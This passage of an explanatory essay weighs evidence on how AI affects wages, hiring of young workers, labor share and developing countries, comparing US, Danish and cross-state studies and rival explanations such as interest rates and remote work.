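Some historians dispute Allen's account. Gregory Clark thinks that wages grew faster and output more slowly than the usual figures suggest, which would make workers the winners. Allen finds both of Clark's data series unconvincing. Nicholas Crafts agrees with Allen that output per worker grew faster than what wages could buy, but finds that labor's share of income changed little.

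Crafts's two findings are compatible because workers and employers care about different prices. If a weaver's wage rises to buy twice as much cloth but no more bread, the mill owner pays twice as much for labor, measured in the cloth the mill sells, yet the weaver eats no better. In that case, expensive food held back living standards, and owners did not keep the difference as profit. Allen's figures in current prices show a smaller fall in the labor share, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841.

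The evidence that living standards stagnated is therefore stronger than the evidence that income shifted to owners. The episode still matters for the size reading of the distributional claim, because output per worker was growing by only 0.63% a year while wages were flat. Workers can miss out on the gains from a new technology for decades even without explosive growth.

### American automation since 1980

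Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels' Pause* (2019) compared recent American history to Allen's first phase, with rapid technological progress, stagnant pay for typical workers and soaring profits. In a 2022 study of automation's effect on pay, Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed 50% to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to falling relative pay for groups that had specialized in routine tasks in fast-automating industries. Most of these losses happened while the overall economy was growing at an ordinary rate.

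Different groups of workers have lost out at different times. In the 1990s and 2000s, low-skill and high-skill jobs grew faster than middle-skill jobs, according to research summarized in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. From 2016 to 2022, high-skill jobs grew fastest. AI may reverse that pattern, since well-paid jobs score highest on most measures of exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up.

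New kinds of work have helped people recover from past automation. Brookings cites evidence that newly created occupations have added to employment, especially when the technology helped workers instead of replacing them. But if AI can also learn the new jobs, then, as Trammell argues, new machines would no longer need people to run them, and the last step of Allen's mechanism fails. The British recovery is therefore good evidence about AI that does part of the work, but not about AI that can do any job a company invents.

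### Who gains when workers use AI

The best-known workplace study of AI had hopeful results. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents at a company that was gradually introducing an AI assistant, which suggested replies during chats with customers. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents resolved about a third more, while the most experienced hardly gained. The assistant was trained on past chats, so it may have passed on some of what the best agents knew.

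Later studies confirm this pattern for simple tasks but not for complex ones. In *AI and jobs* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues reviewed the experiments up to September 2025. They count a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of four features: how much knowledge it needs, how unclear its goals are, how much it depends on other tasks, and how much context it requires.

| Type of evidence | Finding |
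|---|---|
| Controlled experiments | Productivity rises by 20% to 60% |
| Experiments in real workplaces | Productivity rises by 15% to 30% |
| Simple tasks | Inexperienced and weaker workers usually gain most |
| Complex tasks | Sometimes the less skilled gain more, sometimes the more skilled |

More than 70% of the experiments used simple tasks, so the evidence that AI narrows gaps between workers comes mostly from work where that result is expected. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also warn about "passive pasting", or handing in the AI's answer unchanged. A novice who does this will match an expert's score without learning anything, and the employer may question whether it needs the novice. Workers gain more from AI if they know the project well and can judge their own abilities accurately, which should favor experienced people.

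AI has also made some workers perform worse. Brookings mentions one study in which it slowed software developers down and another in which consultants did worse because they relied on it for tasks beyond its abilities. These results may not hold for newer systems. A third study found that people in jobs more exposed to AI worked longer hours and were less satisfied, so workers can be worse off even when output rises.

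Higher productivity also doesn't guarantee higher pay or a secure job. If every agent in a call center resolves 14% more issues, a company that needed 100 agents can handle the same number of calls with 88. Call centers lose staff all the time, so the company can shrink without firing anyone by hiring fewer novices, the people the assistant helped most. In testimony to the US Senate in June, Rinehart (2026) said that the workers AI could most easily replace are not the ones who benefit from using it.

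### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to compare employment before and after ChatGPT's release. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. In August 2025 they reported a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs.

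The gap has grown since. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) uses a different measure, which put the gap at 15% in mid-2025 and 19% in June 2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

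Brynjolfsson and colleagues report several other facts that help narrow down the cause:

- Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.
- The fall comes mainly from less hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs.
- Employment has fallen where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where they mostly use it as an aid, employment is flat or rising.
- Base pay has hardly changed.

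Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, updated monthly, shows that employment of the youngest software developers and customer service representatives has fallen while employment of older ones has grown. Among home health aides, whose work AI barely affects, employment has grown most for the youngest. Among young workers, 44% of women and 32% of men are in the occupations most exposed to AI. In those occupations, young women's employment has been shrinking by 4.5% a year and young men's by 2.5%. Women's employment has also grown more slowly than men's in occupations with little exposure, so AI probably explains only part of the difference.

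SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still call their results descriptive, because a gap between two groups of occupations can have causes other than AI.

### Studies that find little effect

The most careful evidence against a large effect comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in eleven exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, programmers and teachers. They linked the answers of 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces to official records of monthly earnings and hours. They then compared how earnings and hours changed after chatbots arrived, both between chatbot users and similar non-users and between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that didn't.

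By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, neither comparison showed any effect on average earnings or hours, and the data ruled out effects larger than 2%. This was also true of people who used chatbots every day or said they saved a lot of time. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard found that time savings averaged 3% and that employers passed little of the benefit on in wages.

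About 17% of chatbot users whose employers promoted AI had taken on new tasks because of it, compared with about 8% of those whose employers did not. Many of these tasks involved checking AI output or fitting AI tools into existing work. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or office work. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, though too few people moved to affect the average. This doesn't prove that chatbots raised their pay, because people who change occupation may be unusually ambitious.

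Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI fell in Denmark too, but it fell about as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbot use as at those that did. This seriously weakens the case that firms are replacing young workers with AI.

Martha Gimbel and colleagues looked for effects across the whole US labor market in the Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). They found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change had begun before AI was widely used. Exposure to AI had no visible relationship with employment or unemployment. According to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived*, they also found no increase in the share of unemployed people who came from exposed occupations. But this test could easily miss the people in Brynjolfsson's study, because a graduate who has never had a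 job has no previous occupation to record.

### Pay and profits

In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Scott Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, compared 205 occupations and found no overall relationship between exposure to AI and wage growth since late 2022. He did find one when he accounted for the experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers in an occupation out-earn beginners. The table shows how wage growth changes when an occupation's exposure rises by one standard deviation, a typical difference between occupations.

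| Experience premium | Change in yearly wage growth |
|---|---|
| None | −0.28 percentage points |
| 40% (the median occupation) | −0.05 points, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Among the highest tenth | +0.2 points |

Davis argues that AI can replace what people learn from textbooks but not what they learn from experience. Experience adds relatively little to the pay of fast-food cooks and ticket agents, while experienced lawyers and marketing specialists earn more than twice as much as beginners. If he is right, AI makes a new graduate's education less valuable and an experienced colleague's judgment more valuable.

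A rise in average pay doesn't always mean that workers got raises. Davis reports that weekly pay in computer systems design has risen 16.7% since late 2022, compared with 7.5% nationally, while employment in the industry has fallen 5%. Some of that rise in pay may come from hiring fewer beginners. Suppose a firm has one junior earning $1,000 a week and one senior earning $2,000. If the junior leaves and isn't replaced, the firm's average pay rises by a third even though the senior's pay hasn't changed.

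Another wage study found much worse results for low-paid workers. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations by how much people actually use Anthropic's Claude for the work. They report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the high-use occupations after 2023 and no effect on employment. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 24.3% for service workers, while top earners had no decline.

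They estimate a total loss of $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, so they seem to mean that wages ended up about 6.7% lower, not that the growth rate slipped from, say, 3% to 2.8%. If so, service workers would be earning about a quarter less than they otherwise would, which is hard to believe. Pay for low-wage work also rose unusually fast just after the pandemic and then slowed, and some of the loss they attribute to AI may come from that slowdown.

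Makridis and Johnston reached a different conclusion again in the study with the broadest coverage, which used official records from 2017 to 2024 for more than 95% of US employers. They compared the same industries across states where different shares of workers had been in occupations exposed to AI before the pandemic. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, output was about 10% higher by 2024, employment 3.9% higher and total wages 4.8% higher.

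If workers receive 60% of output and output rises 10%, a 4.8% rise in wages is worth 2.9% of the original output. Workers would get 29 cents of each extra dollar and owners would get the other 71. The labor share would fall from 60% to about 57% (60 × 1.048 ÷ 1.10). Makridis and Johnston give a fall of five points, but their own figures imply about three.

Employment rose by about 4% where AI helps people do their work. Where AI can work alone, employment did not change significantly and total wages fell slightly. The employment gains were concentrated in states where people change jobs often, and were close to zero elsewhere. Makridis and Johnston conclude that workers gain mainly by moving into new roles, and want governments to remove obstacles such as unnecessary licensing rules.

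AI may not have caused all of these gains, because they began in 2021, before most companies had any generative AI. Makridis and Johnston point to early tools such as GitHub Copilot, which writes code, but most programmers could not get Copilot until mid-2022. Industries that employ many programmers and marketers also did well in 2021 because of cheap credit and online shopping. The researchers controlled for nationwide trends in each industry, but a boom that was stronger in some states than others could still look like an effect of AI.

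### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Data | Who is compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payrolls to June 2026 | Young people in more and less exposed occupations | 19% employment gap |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish surveys and official records to December 2024 | Chatbot users and non-users in the same occupations | No effect on pay or hours above 2% |
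| Yale Budget Lab | US data to 2025 | The whole labor market over time | No visible effect |
| Davis | US wages in 205 occupations | More and less exposed occupations | No overall effect, but beginners lose relative to experienced workers |
| Edlich and Slok | US wages in 321 occupations to 2025 | Occupations with high and low use of AI | Lower pay, mostly for low earners |
| Makridis and Johnston | Records of over 95% of US employers to 2024 | The same industries in different states | More output and jobs, with most of the gain going to owners |

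Some of these results are compatible. People aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the ADP sample in November 2022. If nearly 60% of them worked in the two most exposed groups, a 19% shortfall among those workers would equal about 0.8% of all jobs in the sample. A study of the whole labor market could easily miss a loss of that size, even though it is a big loss for the people affected.

Timing explains more of the disagreement. With all their controls included, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no statistically significant fall in jobs exposed to AI until 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab thinks causes other than AI probably explain the earlier declines. The Danish data end in 2024 and mostly cover people who asked a chatbot for help, not companies that gave whole tasks to AI agents.

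Humlum and Vestergaard compare firms that encourage chatbots with firms that don't, so they cannot detect an effect that is equal in both. For example, a marketing agency without chatbots may stop hiring juniors because it is losing clients to an agency that has them, or because it expects to need fewer juniors soon. In both cases AI would have reduced jobs for young people without making the two agencies look different. This is a possible objection to the Danish result, but nobody has shown that it is true.

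Makridis and Johnston make a related criticism and add that Danish wages might not respond to AI because collective agreements cover about 82% of workers in Denmark, compared with about 12% in the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that most people in their sample negotiate pay every year, that Danish firms can hire and fire about as easily as American ones, and that they found no effect even in occupations with flexible pay. Their reply is convincing for wages but doesn't address effects that spread between firms.

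Researchers also measure exposure differently, some by what AI could do and others by what people use it for. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on the first measure and low on the second. A clerk whose employer has not yet bought an AI system could count as highly exposed in one study and barely exposed in another.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and 1.5 million missing jobs

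The newest and largest estimate of lost jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. In November 2026 they calculated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall came mostly from employers not hiring people rather than from layoffs.

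The gap is about 4.5% of the 33.4 million white-collar jobs that the old trend predicts, and about 1% of all US jobs. It measures how far employment is from that trend, so it does not show how many jobs AI has taken. The trend might have ended without AI, and the decline began in spring 2023, when few companies had done much with the technology. The report's subtitle, as listed by the Burning Glass Institute, mentions AI "narrowing the first rung of office careers", but the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

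The report has somewhat better evidence about beginners. In the year to June 2026, the share of job postings open to them in industries that use a lot of AI was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average. In the broader economy, the share had hardly changed.

Interest rates are the main rival explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and companies that expect loans to be expensive tend to stop hiring before they lay people off. Iscenko and Millet (2026), economists at Google, found that job postings in occupations exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Google has an interest in this finding because it sells AI, but Brookings mentions another group of researchers who found much the same thing.

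Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect overall employment but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in AI-exposed occupations. In August they added that the gap remains when they control for exposure to interest rates, and that it kept growing long after rates had peaked. Long-term rates rose again in 2026, which weakens this last argument.

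The evidence against the over-hiring explanation is stronger. The gap persists even after excluding technology firms and computer occupations, where the hiring boom was most notorious. By November 2022, young workers in exposed jobs had already returned to roughly their relative position before the pandemic, so a return to normal after the boom can't explain the further fall of almost a fifth.

Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation because, like AI, it could hurt beginners most. They learn by watching colleagues, which is difficult from home. According to McKinsey, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the gap remains after controlling for remote work, but they don't claim to have settled the question.

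The gap shrinks when they account for education. Jobs exposed to AI employ many graduates, and graduates have had a hard time generally. Quartz (2026) reports that 41.5% of recent graduates were in jobs that don't require a degree in early 2026, and quotes an explanation that attributes this to an oversupply of people with degrees. But AI could be one reason graduates are struggling, and if so, controlling for education would hide part of its effect.

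The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some of it appeared before many people used generative AI. AI is probably responsible for part of the decline in young people's employment in exposed jobs since 2024. The evidence isn't good enough to say whether AI accounts for most of the gap or a small part of it, and the evidence is even weaker for the 1.5 million missing jobs. Companies' own explanations don't help much, because executives would rather credit AI for a hiring freeze than admit they hired too many people.

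### The labor share and wealth

Official figures also show a shift toward owners. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labor share at about 54% for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. This figure covers private businesses other than farms, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60% in the economic models. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest 1% of households held nearly a third of all household wealth at the time, about the highest share on record.

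AI cannot have caused most of this, because labor shares in rich countries have been falling since the 1980s. Makridis and Johnston's results suggest that AI may be continuing the trend, but a national labor share also changes with oil prices, taxes and the business cycle. In the short run, AI has more plausibly affected wealth by raising the stock prices of AI companies. Those gains go mainly to people who already own a lot of stock, and a fall in prices would erase some of them.

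Makridis and Johnston also say owners' gains may be temporary. Companies that adopt AI first can keep the savings as profit until their competitors adopt it and prices fall. In that case customers would eventually receive much of the 71 cents, as Andreessen predicts. But owners' gains could also last a long time, as they did during Engels' pause.

### Rich and poor countries

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, found in 2025 that one in four workers worldwide has a job with some exposure to generative AI (cited in Greathouse, 2026, *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*). The ILO expects AI to change more jobs than it replaces. Only a small share of jobs are highly exposed, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put that share at 5.5% in high-income countries and 0.4% in low-income ones. In high-income countries, the share is 8.5% for women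 and 3.9% for men, largely because more women do clerical work.

These numbers depend a lot on the definition. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund used a much broader one and counted 60% of jobs in rich countries as exposed, compared with 26% in low-income countries. Both sets of figures show more exposure in rich countries, but exposure isn't the same as harm. A chatbot poses little threat to a farmer or market trader, though it may not help them much either. Access is also a problem, since only about a quarter of people in the poorest countries use the internet, compared with more than nine in ten in high-income countries.

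National averages also hide the jobs that matter most to some developing countries. Most of the agents in the call-center study worked in the Philippines, where support work for foreign companies is a major industry. The AI assistant made them more productive, but a company that can fully automate support has no reason to pay human agents in any country. Online freelancers face similar competition. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand on online platforms fell by 20% to 50% for easily replaced skills such as writing and translation, while demand for AI-related work rose. A translator in a poor country can lose foreign clients even if few local employers use AI.

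AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries in two ways. Rich countries may get most of the productivity gains because they have more office work to improve, and poor countries may lose export jobs that once offered a way to catch up. There is much less direct evidence about this than about American graduates, because few poor countries have payroll records as detailed as those in Denmark or the United States.

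### Small effects now and extreme outcomes later

Labor-market data are useful for testing predictions with a near deadline. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030 has similar unemployment. If Amodei is right, the effect should soon be too large to attribute to interest rates. So far, the change has been much smaller. According to Brookings, the mix of occupations has been changing about as fast as it did after the arrival of commercial computers in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996.

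But small effects so far are weak evidence against explosive growth later. Fewer than a fifth of US firms were using AI in any way when the Brookings review came out, and earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic statistics. People who expect AI to do nearly all work by 2035 and people who expect it to level off next year could both have predicted roughly the labor market of 2026.

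Bayes' rule shows how little such data should change a forecast. Suppose someone puts the chance of explosive growth by 2040 at 10% and thinks a hiring gap like the one in the ADP data is twice as likely if such growth is coming than if it isn't. The gap should raise their forecast to about 18%. If the gap is equally likely either way, because interest rates or remote work could have produced it, the forecast should stay at 10%.

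Payroll records provide even less evidence about human extinction. The pessimists' argument depends on what goals future systems have and whether people can control them, and even perfectly obedient AI can replace a company's junior programmers.
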